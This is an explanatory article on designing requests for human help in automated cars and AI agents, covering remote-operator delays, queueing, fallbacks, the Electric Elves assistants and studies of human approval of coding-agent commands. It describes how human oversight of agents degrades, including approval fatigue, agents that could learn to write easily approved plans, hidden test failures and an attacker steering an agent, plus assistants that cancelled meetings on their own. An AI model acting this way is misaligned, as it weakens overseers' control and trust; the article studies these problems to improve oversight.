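Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that results get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long, and they suggest adapting it to the driver. For example, a car whose cabin camera detects a phone in the driver's hand could warn the driver a second or two earlier.

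However, a car can give an earlier warning only if it gets information about the problem early enough. It can plan for a motorway exit several kilometres ahead. But if a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a fallen load 250 metres ahead, it will reach the load in 6.9 seconds, and a better alert cannot lengthen that time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensors with a longer range, or cars that warn each other.

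### Network delay

A driver in the car receives the request almost instantly, but a remote operator has to wait for it to arrive over a network. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* gives the following one-way figures, with a dash where it gives none:

| Company | Usual delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
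|---|---|---|
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 | – |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional, vehicle to operator | 300 | – |
| Motional, operator to vehicle | 80 | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case operator response time. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora designs its driverless trucks to stay safe even if no operator responds.

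Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 40 km/h, a car moves 3.3 metres in that time. If a child steps into the road, the remote driver sees it late, and the car travels further before the brake command reaches it. The driver's constant small steering corrections also arrive slightly late.

The same delay may be harmless when the operator only gives advice. The car still brakes for the child by itself, and advice that the left lane is closed will almost certainly still be true 300 milliseconds later. Markey's office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for advice. A delay can still be unsafe, because a school bus can switch on its signals just after the camera takes the picture the operator sees. A suitable limit would depend on how quickly the answer can become wrong.

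Markey's office asks whether a slow connection could have contributed to the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. That operator was in Michigan, and Waymo's usual delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds, so an outdated picture seems an unlikely explanation unless the connection was much slower than usual. A system can avoid acting on old answers by giving each one an expiry time. May Mobility told Markey in a letter that its vehicles do not carry out expired commands.

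Network delay is usually a small part of the time budget for advice. Compared with an operator in the United States, an overseas operator adds 0.1 seconds in each direction, or 0.2 seconds out of the taxi's 10.7. The larger delays are the wait for an operator and the operator's thinking time.

Markey asked how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a person starts work on it. Waymo answered with the median transmission time, which leaves out the time taken to assign the request to someone and review it. Waymo adds in its letter that the average time from request to answer, including these steps, is "a matter of seconds", which could mean 3 seconds or 30.

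### Waiting for a free operator

The standard formula for waiting times with several operators is the *Erlang C* formula, which comes from telephone engineering. Let m be the number of operators and s the average time a request keeps an operator busy. Let a be the average number of requests that arrive during a period of length s. The chance that a new request has to wait is

W = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹/(m − 1)! + T), where T = (aᵐ/m!) × m/(m − a).

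The average wait, counting requests answered immediately as zero, is

W × s / (m − a).

Suppose ten operators receive 16 requests a minute, and each request takes 30 seconds, including the time spent watching the vehicle follow the advice. On average, 8 requests arrive every 30 seconds, so a is 8. T is then about 1,479 and the other terms in the denominator add up to about 2,136, so W is 1,479/3,615, or 41 per cent. The average wait is 0.41 × 30/2, or about 6 seconds.

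The wait grows quickly as the operators approach full capacity:

| Requests per minute | Time operators are busy | Requests that wait | Average wait | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 0.2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 41% | 6 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 67% | 20 seconds | 126 seconds |
| 19.2 | 96% | 86% | 64 seconds | 334 seconds |

When the load rises by 20 per cent, from 16 to 19.2 requests a minute, the average wait becomes about ten times as long because requests arrive irregularly. When several arrive together, the operators need spare capacity to clear the queue, and at 19.2 requests a minute they have almost none. At 20 or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as the load continues.

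The taxi's time budget included one second for this step. With 10 requests a minute, about 3 per cent of requests would wait longer. With 16, about 38 per cent would, although the median wait would still be zero.

The same formula works for one developer answering questions from several software agents. If each question takes a minute to answer, the average wait is one minute at 30 questions an hour and four minutes at 48.

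A large group of operators can be busier than a small one without causing long waits. If seventy operators were busy 80 per cent of the time, only about 5 per cent of requests would have to wait, and the average wait over all requests would be 0.1 seconds. This works only if any operator can take any request. If a company splits ten operators into two teams of five and divides the same work equally between them, the average wait rises from 6 to 17 seconds.

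In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43. This ratio does not show whether 70 is enough. The cars were making over 400,000 trips a week, or about 40 a minute on average. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 people who are busy 80 per cent of the time can handle 112 requests a minute, or nearly three for every trip.

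The true capacity could be higher or lower. Waymo says that the vast majority of requests resolve themselves before anyone answers, which reduces the operators' work. But operators can take only the types of request they are certified for, so not all of the 70 can answer every request. Demand also peaks at busy times of day. Waymo does not publish how often its cars ask for help.

### When many vehicles ask at once

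The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so that one car's request does not make another's more likely. If that were true, an average of 16 requests a minute would produce a minute with 40 or more about once in six years. But a single power cut can cause such a surge at any time, because many cars meet the same problem at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

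The average workload probably does not explain the backlog. Even if all 7,000 crossings had led to a 30-second request, spread evenly over ten hours, the load of about 12 requests a minute would have kept only six operators busy. The requests must have been much more concentrated, taken much longer, or needed staff with a particular certification. Waymo has not published enough detail to show which, and its attorney said the number of cars stalled by these delays was a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

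Suppose that, in a surge, 500 cars ask for help at the same moment, and that 70 operators are free and take exactly 30 seconds for each request. The operators answer in rounds of 70, so the average car waits 92 seconds before anyone looks at its request, and the last ten wait three and a half minutes. If the operators also have to handle 100 ordinary requests a minute, they can clear only 40 of the extra ones a minute, and the backlog lasts about twelve minutes. Cars that move on may meet another dark signal and ask again.

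The power cut also seems to have affected the network. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network failed and cars lost contact with the company. Most pulled over, but there were 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. Lost contact is a different explanation from a queue of requests, though both could have happened.

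One event may delay two steps at once. If a slow network and a full queue each occur 1 per cent of the time and are independent, they would coincide only once in 10,000 cases. If power cuts cause both, they could coincide nearly once in 100.

Delayed answers can also make the original problem worse. SFist reports that Bilal Mahmood, a San Francisco supervisor, said stalled Waymo cars obstructed emergency vehicles trying to reach the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

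Hiring more operators is an expensive way to prepare for such a surge. To start on all 500 requests within ten seconds, a company would need nearly 500 people on duty, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would help in a long emergency, but they could help with the first wave of requests only if they started work within minutes.

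Reducing the number of requests usually takes fewer resources. Waymo said it had added the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and that it was now giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In effect, the company answers the question once for the whole fleet. This removes the queue but also the separate check at each intersection, so a mistake in the shared information could affect every car.

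Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, also limits demand. According to its letter to Markey, it monitors how busy its operators are and can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of taxis available. Reducing the number of taxis works well when demand builds up over an hour, but it helps much less during a citywide power cut, because the cars that need help are already on the road.

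## Acting while the request waits and when nobody answers

Some requests will go unanswered however many operators a company employs, because the person is asleep or, as in the San Francisco power cut, too many cars need help at once. The designer should therefore choose a deadline and a fallback for every request before the system sends it.

The deadline for an answer depends on the fallback. The taxi approaching the cones had 10.7 seconds because it needed the last 31 metres to brake. If its fallback were instead turning into a side street 60 metres before the cones, it would have at most 8 seconds. The fallback also affects whether a system should start a job. An agent that cannot safely pause halfway through moving a database should get every approval before it begins.

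### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | Suits cases in which | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | Doing nothing is harmless | The action would prevent harm |
| Go ahead | A mistake is cheap and easy to undo | A mistake is serious, or an attacker can influence the action |
| Continue only reversible work | Some of the work doesn't depend on the answer | The work relies on a guess about the answer |
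| Ask someone else | Another person knows enough to decide | The same event has made everyone unavailable |
| Buy time | Postponing costs little | Delay harms other people, or the danger arrives anyway |
| Move to a safe state | The system can reach one | Stopping, or getting to the stopping place, is dangerous |

An agent that goes ahead when nobody answers treats silence as consent, although the person may never have seen the request. As Scerri and colleagues point out, an agent that asks by email may not know whether the user has read the message. If an attacker had steered a coding agent towards a harmful command, the agent would run it if the developer was away and didn't answer.

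Treating an unanswered request as refused is safer for most commands. But suppose an agent finds that a server is leaking customer data and asks permission to disconnect it. If nobody answers overnight and the agent treats the request as refused, the leak continues until morning. The developer should decide in advance whether the agent may disconnect the server without approval.

Passing an unanswered question to a second person may not bring an answer sooner. Suppose two developers each take ten minutes to answer on average, and a question still waiting is equally likely to be answered in the next minute however long it has waited. If the agent asks one developer, it has a 63 per cent chance of an answer within ten minutes. The chance is the same if it withdraws the question after five minutes and sends it to the other developer. Asking both at the start raises the chance to 86 per cent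 but interrupts two people. Passing the question on does help if the first developer may have gone home.

### One transfer is often not enough

Scerri and colleagues discovered the problems with simple fallbacks in Electric Elves, a system they used themselves at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. It gave each researcher a software assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and helped find speakers for research talks. Most often, Friday had to decide whether its user would reach a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better, but constant questions would have been a nuisance.

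The first version learned two sets of rules from its user's earlier choices, one for what to do and one for whether to ask. If it asked, it waited indefinitely. Colleagues arrived at the meeting room and wasted their time waiting for a decision that never came. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided for itself. This worked better at first, but when the system ran around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

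- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised wrongly from past examples.
- Another reached the time limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A fourth reached the time limit and volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give.

Scerri and colleagues blame rigid transfers of control for two problems. An agent committed to waiting for a person may get no answer, and one committed to deciding alone may decide badly. A time limit that returns every decision to the agent after five minutes only delays the second problem.

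Their alternative is a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence of steps that the agent plans in advance and follows until somebody makes the decision. They write each strategy as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and a number in brackets sets a time limit in minutes. The five-minute rule is therefore H(5)A.

The letter D stands for a change that relieves the time pressure, such as telling colleagues that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. In the strategy HDA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, and decides for itself if the user still hasn't replied. A D step is useful for the amount of time it gains, but it disrupts other people's plans.

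### When to take a decision back

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each. They consider how good each party's decision would be, how likely an answer is at each moment, how much waiting costs, and what a postponement costs and gains. For a strategy that asks a person and takes the decision back after T minutes, the expected utility is

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)].

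Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the total penalty for waiting t minutes. f(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(T) is the chance that no answer has arrived by time T. The first term covers cases where the person answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. Answers arrive at random after 10 minutes on average, and after t minutes, waiting costs 0.04t per minute. The total cost of waiting is then 0.02t², and the formula simplifies to

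EU(T) = 6 + 0.4T × e^(−T/10).

| When the agent takes the decision back | Chance that the person has answered | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately, without asking | 0% | 6.00 |
| After 5 minutes | 39% | 7.21 |
| After 10 minutes | 63% | 7.47 |
| After 20 minutes | 86% | 7.08 |
| After 60 minutes | 99.8% | 6.06 |
| Never | 100% | 6.00 |

The best time to stop waiting is after 10 minutes. By then, the loss from waiting has reached 0.4 per minute. The chance of an answer in the next minute is about 10 per cent, and an answer would improve the decision by 4, so the expected gain is also about 0.4. After that, the loss is larger than the expected gain. In this example, waiting until the person answers is no better than never asking, even though the person always answers eventually.

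The best time limit depends on how quickly the person tends to answer and how good the agent's own decision would be. Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computers and an hour on a handheld device. With the other figures unchanged, the agent should wait 20 minutes for a user in the office but less than 2 minutes for one with a handheld device, because each minute of waiting for a slower person is less likely to bring an answer. If the agent's own decision were worth 1 instead of 6, the agent should wait 22.5 minutes for the person who takes 10 minutes on average. A fixed limit of five minutes would be too long for the handheld user and too short in the other two cases.

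The model allows an exception to the rule that every request needs a deadline. If each minute of waiting loses a constant 0.3 and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, the agent should wait indefinitely, because the expected gain from each minute is 0.4. But silence usually makes an answer less likely. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the person has gone home. After about three minutes without an answer, the chance that they are still there falls below 75 per cent and the expected gain from another minute falls below 0.3, so the agent should take the decision back.

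### Postponing the deadline

In the first example, suppose the agent can postpone the meeting by 10 minutes when its time limit expires. This returns the waiting cost to zero, and the agent can wait another 10 minutes for an answer. From that point on, the decision is worth 7.47 instead of 6, so postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.47.

If every postponement carries the same penalty, however, the calculation gives the same result ten minutes later, and the agent should postpone again. A meeting can end up being moved 50 times this way. Colleagues find each new delay more annoying than the last. If the penalty is 0.5 for the first postponement, 1 for the second and 2 for the third, the agent should postpone at most twice. Electric Elves raised the penalty with each delay, which effectively ruled out a fourth.

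Scerri and colleagues prove that no number of postponements is best in every situation. Postponing helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because the extra time is unnecessary when the person is very likely to answer soon and useless when they almost certainly won't. Longer strategies aren't always better either. In random tests with up to 25 people or agents who could decide, the best strategy usually had fewer than eight steps.

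### How the revised office system worked

The revised Friday used a *Markov decision process*, a planning method that accounts for how each action changes the probabilities of later events. For each meeting, it chose the best action for each of 2,800 possible situations, defined by details such as the user's location and the time left. If the user left the office, for example, Friday could switch to a different strategy.

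Users could also set firm limits. Some forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who always answered questions in the office could forbid Friday to act alone while they were there. These limits are useful because users may know things about their own habits that the model's probabilities don't reflect.

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. For most users, the assistants made at least half of the meeting delays without being told to. Scerri and colleagues report that the revised system never repeated the four kinds of mistake described above.

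This is encouraging, but the researchers were among the users of the system they assessed, and they did not run the old and new versions side by side. The model also treated every answer from a user as correct. Some users began arriving a minute or two early so that the assistant would not count them as late and delay the meeting.

### The motorway car's deadline

The motorway car can't calculate a new strategy for each driver, because regulators need limits they can check. The following times come from the March 2023 text of the United Nations regulation, which includes amendments that took effect on 4 January 2023. A manufacturer would have to check for later amendments.

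For a planned event, such as the car's exit from the motorway, the car must issue the transition demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres during the ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally intends for this stop. The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down in the meantime.

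For an unplanned event, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The sequence is then:

| Time after the demand starts | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both, and shuts off films or other entertainment on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds a physical signal, such as vibration or a brief tug of the brakes |
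| 10 seconds at the earliest, except after a severe failure | Starts the *minimum risk manoeuvre*, the regulation's name for the fallback stop, with its hazard lights on |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a halt, if it was travelling at 130 km/h and brakes at 4 metres per second squared from the tenth second |

The car keeps driving throughout the ten seconds and may slow down to give the driver more time. The driver can take over even after the fallback has begun, so a late response is still useful.

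During the ten-second wait, the system must avoid collisions by itself, and it needs the driver's answer only to continue the journey. It must therefore be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. If it detects a fallen load 250 metres ahead while travelling at 130 km/h, it can stop by braking at 2.6 metres per second squared. If it detects the load only 120 metres ahead, it must brake at 5.4, which the regulation classes as an emergency manoeuvre because it exceeds 5.

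### Checking that the driver is available

The car must also check whether the driver will be able to respond. It must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

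These delays can add up to more than a minute. If a driver falls asleep just after the car has detected both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to notice, warn for 15 seconds, wait another 10 and then take 9 to stop. In those 64 seconds it could travel more than two kilometres at 130 km/h. It might take longer, because the ten-second rule sets only the earliest time the fallback can start. A delay this long is acceptable only if the automated system can drive safely throughout.

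A driver can be available without being ready to drive. Someone reading email blinks and moves their head, but doesn't know what the traffic is doing. The regulation therefore uses a stricter test during the handover. If the driver responds by taking hold of the wheel, the system switches off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The driver can also take over by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.

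### The UN's wider rules

These fixed times apply only to automated lane keeping. The UN's wider rules for automated driving, which its vehicle forum approved in June 2026, are not yet in force. One version, draft Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) announced on 30 July that the draft will be adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months. A UN official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects this to happen in January 2027.

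The other version is for a separate agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China. Each country is then expected to start bringing the rules into its own system, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes more emphasis on monitoring vehicles in use and on the manufacturer's *safety case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. A car that depends on a person to take over must still move to a lower-risk state by itself if that person does not respond, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China's new national standard has a similar requirement and will apply to new models from 1 July 2027.

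### Staying safe when a transfer fails

In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) makes a fallback a general requirement. He calls a system *semi-autonomous* if it can work alone under some conditions but may need a person to complete its task. The system is in a *live state* if it can still reach its goal, with human help if necessary. Otherwise, it has reached a *dead end*. A Mars rover that stops, keeps its battery charged and waits for instructions is in a live state, while one with an empty battery it cannot recharge has reached a dead end.

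A semi-autonomous system that plans for human help is *strong* if it always stays in a safe state until that help arrives, and *weak* if it can't guarantee this. Whether a system is strong depends on what its designer assumes about people. For example, a warehouse robot that can wait three hours on its battery is strong if somebody always comes within two hours, but weak if help can take four.

Zilberstein considers wrong human actions as well as late ones, so a strong system may have to override an instruction that leads to a dead end. The regulation for motorway cars permits a similar override in a narrow case, when the car detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision. The car may then reduce or suppress the effect of that input. Such exceptions need care because a system that can override a person's mistakes could also override a correct instruction.

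Zilberstein proposes that the system give staying in a live state strict priority over finishing the task efficiently. Suppose an agent can move a database in two ways. One takes 10 minutes but leaves the database unusable if an approval doesn't arrive halfway through. The other takes 20 minutes but can be paused at any point. A planner that weighed safety against time might choose the faster method if the approver was usually prompt, but one that follows Zilberstein's ordering chooses the slower method.

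The approach may also save computing time. A robot often can't work out its entire plan before it moves, but it may be able to make sure that each step leaves it a way to stay safe, without knowing how it will finish. Zilberstein presented this as a hypothesis. He later worked with Wray and Pineda on transferring control between a person and an automated system, and they tested their approach in a driving simulator, according to DSIAC, a US defence research information centre.

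A strict order is difficult to apply when no option is completely safe. Nearly every manoeuvre on a road carries some small risk, so a planner that allowed only risk-free manoeuvres would keep the vehicle parked. The designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### When stopping is dangerous

A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway is in a live state by Zilberstein's definition, because a person could still drive it to its destination, but it is not in a safe state. His paper uses "live" and "safe" almost interchangeably, which works for a rover on Mars but not for a car that other traffic could hit.

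The regulation for motorway cars requires the fallback to end in the place that reduces risk most under the circumstances. Automated driving above 60 km/h is allowed only if the car can change lanes during the fallback, for example to reach the hard shoulder. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 metres per second squared, but during the fallback it aims for a looser limit of 3.7. If the car can't change lanes safely, it may still stop in its own lane.

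Whether the car should stop at once or drive on to a better place depends on what has gone wrong, so a single rule such as "always stop" can be wrong. As an invented example, suppose that stopping in a traffic lane leads to a crash one time in 1,000, and the next lay-by is 40 seconds away. If one camera has failed and the risk of a crash while driving on is 1 in 100,000 per second, driving to the lay-by carries a risk of about 1 in 2,500, so the car should continue. If the steering is failing and the risk is 1 in 10,000 per second, driving there carries a risk of about 1 in 250, so the car should stop immediately.

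The wider UN rules leave much of this choice to manufacturers. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space as possible outcomes. In an April proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE, an engineering standards body, said the draft did not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report stops in one. A regulator that counted only failures to stop would miss a car that stopped on a railway crossing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that further amendments are planned, with final proposals due by January 2029.

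Often the best protection is to ask earlier. A car that can't drive itself through a tunnel should treat the entrance as a planned event and issue its demand while it still has room to stop outside. At 90 km/h, this means issuing the demand at least 328 metres before the entrance, assuming the same ten seconds and braking as before. Similarly, a taxi can wait to enter a junction until there is space for it on the far side.

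A software agent has more freedom because it can often arrange its work so that stopping is harmless. To move a database, it can build a complete copy while the old one stays in use, then ask for approval to switch. If nobody answers, users keep using the old database. The copy will go out of date, so the agent may have to update it before asking again.

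## Preparing the person to decide well

An operator can answer before the deadline and still have little control over what happens. To decide well, the operator has to know what is going on, have the skill to judge it, and read the question carefully. Automation makes this harder because it leaves the operator with little to do until something goes wrong.

### Losing track and losing skill

*Situation awareness* means noticing what matters in a situation, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A driver who looks up from an email may notice brake lights without understanding that the whole lane has stopped.

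*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains, mainly with examples from industrial plants, why people who supervise automatic systems often lack this awareness when they need it. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this. A driver can assess a motorway faster than an operator can assess a chemical plant, but a driver with ten seconds' warning has the same problem.

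Skill also fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner again. Takeovers tend to happen when something is wrong, so they demand more skill than ordinary operation.

Telling the operator to watch more closely doesn't help much. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

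Automation can also hide the first signs of trouble. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine. The pilot learned of the failure only when the autopilot was no longer controlling the aircraft, which then fell thousands of feet. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that gets a test to pass on its twelfth attempt should report the eleven failures.

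Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to a problem, helped them make decisions and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People lost less awareness when they had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information.

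This suggests leaving part of the work to the person, but it matters which part. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students clear boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, with the work divided between student and computer in ten ways. The students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They cleared fewer when the computer also helped to devise the strategy, and they overlooked the most boxes when they did everything by hand. However, this task is very different from driving in motorway traffic, and a later study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describes the evidence on intermediate levels of automation as somewhat mixed.

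### What changes with AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this older research to software agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill needed to supervise it. The developer is usually trying to finish a job while supervising, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them. People who learn a task with an agent may never acquire the skill to judge its work.

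They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often treat people's approval as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on it. Tired people approve plans that are confident and easy to skim. Training could therefore produce agents that write more such plans, which people would then examine even less.

No experiment in the paper shows this loop operating. Some of the evidence for lost skill comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act in the middle of a long plan. This difference makes supervision harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. The evidence is more direct for a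 narrower problem that Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests.

### A planted dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study and did not know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered.

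The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time. Auto mode, the company's automated check, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column helps show whether a person should review the commands that the check allows. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, the testers refused 6, or about 5 per cent. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent.

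Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. If a question costs $2 and an error costs $1,000, this decline raises the chance of error at which the expected-cost rule favours asking from 1.2 to 4 per cent. Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

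Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Research on attention would still predict a decline.

The comparison with the automated check deserves more caution. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, in the post that announced it as the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, or how many the check would have blocked in the same sessions.

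The set-up also removed a person's main advantage over the check, which is knowing what they want. A developer might refuse to delete a folder because it holds a colleague's unfinished work, but a tester in an artificial project has no such knowledge. So 13.6 per cent is a poor estimate for a developer reviewing a command that affects their own customers, but better evidence of what happens when people answer a long series of routine prompts.

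### Approving prompts and rejecting plans

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent. A high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and no others approves 99.9 per cent.

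Users accept nearly every prompt, but when the agent presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this figure does not measure how often they catch errors. Plans come up less often than prompts, and users can compare a plan with what they want without working out what a command does.

According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

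A designer could ask people to approve plans and leave most individual commands to rules and automated checks. But the agent may depart from the plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do. An approved plan should therefore become a set of limits that software can enforce. For example, if the plan covers three files, a change to a fourth should trigger a new request for approval.

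### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of *turns*, compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically 45 seconds.

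Anthropic interprets experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a sign of active supervision. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does, and step in when it goes wrong.

The same figures could also reflect growing reliance. Users who no longer approve actions have given up one chance to stop a mistake, and the rise in interruptions may not make up for it. Full auto-approval was riskier then than it would be today because Anthropic had not yet launched auto mode, in which a second model checks the actions. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often only because they attempt harder tasks.

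About 32 per cent of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. If the 32 per cent figure also holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3 per cent of turns. Nobody knows how often they should have done so, so the interruption rate is not enough to judge whether supervision got better or worse.

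The comparison may also reflect which users stay. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more confident from the start.

The agent also stopped by itself to consult the user. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. The most common reasons were:

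| Why the agent stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude itself sorted the reasons for both the stops and the interruptions. Anthropic adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so frequent stops don't prove good judgement. Still, the list is useful for designing requests, because "allow" and "deny" buttons suit only the last row.

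### Keeping the operator in practice

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. She argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She notes that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely have to step in.

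Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who review software agents regularly work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a rest or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because the operator would stop trusting it. A company can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that some errors are tests. It also has to decide who sees the results, since a record of missed errors can easily be used to rank employees.

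### What a request should contain

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's order records to a new database. The new database requires a customer number for every order, and 1,240 old orders have none. The agent could send this request:

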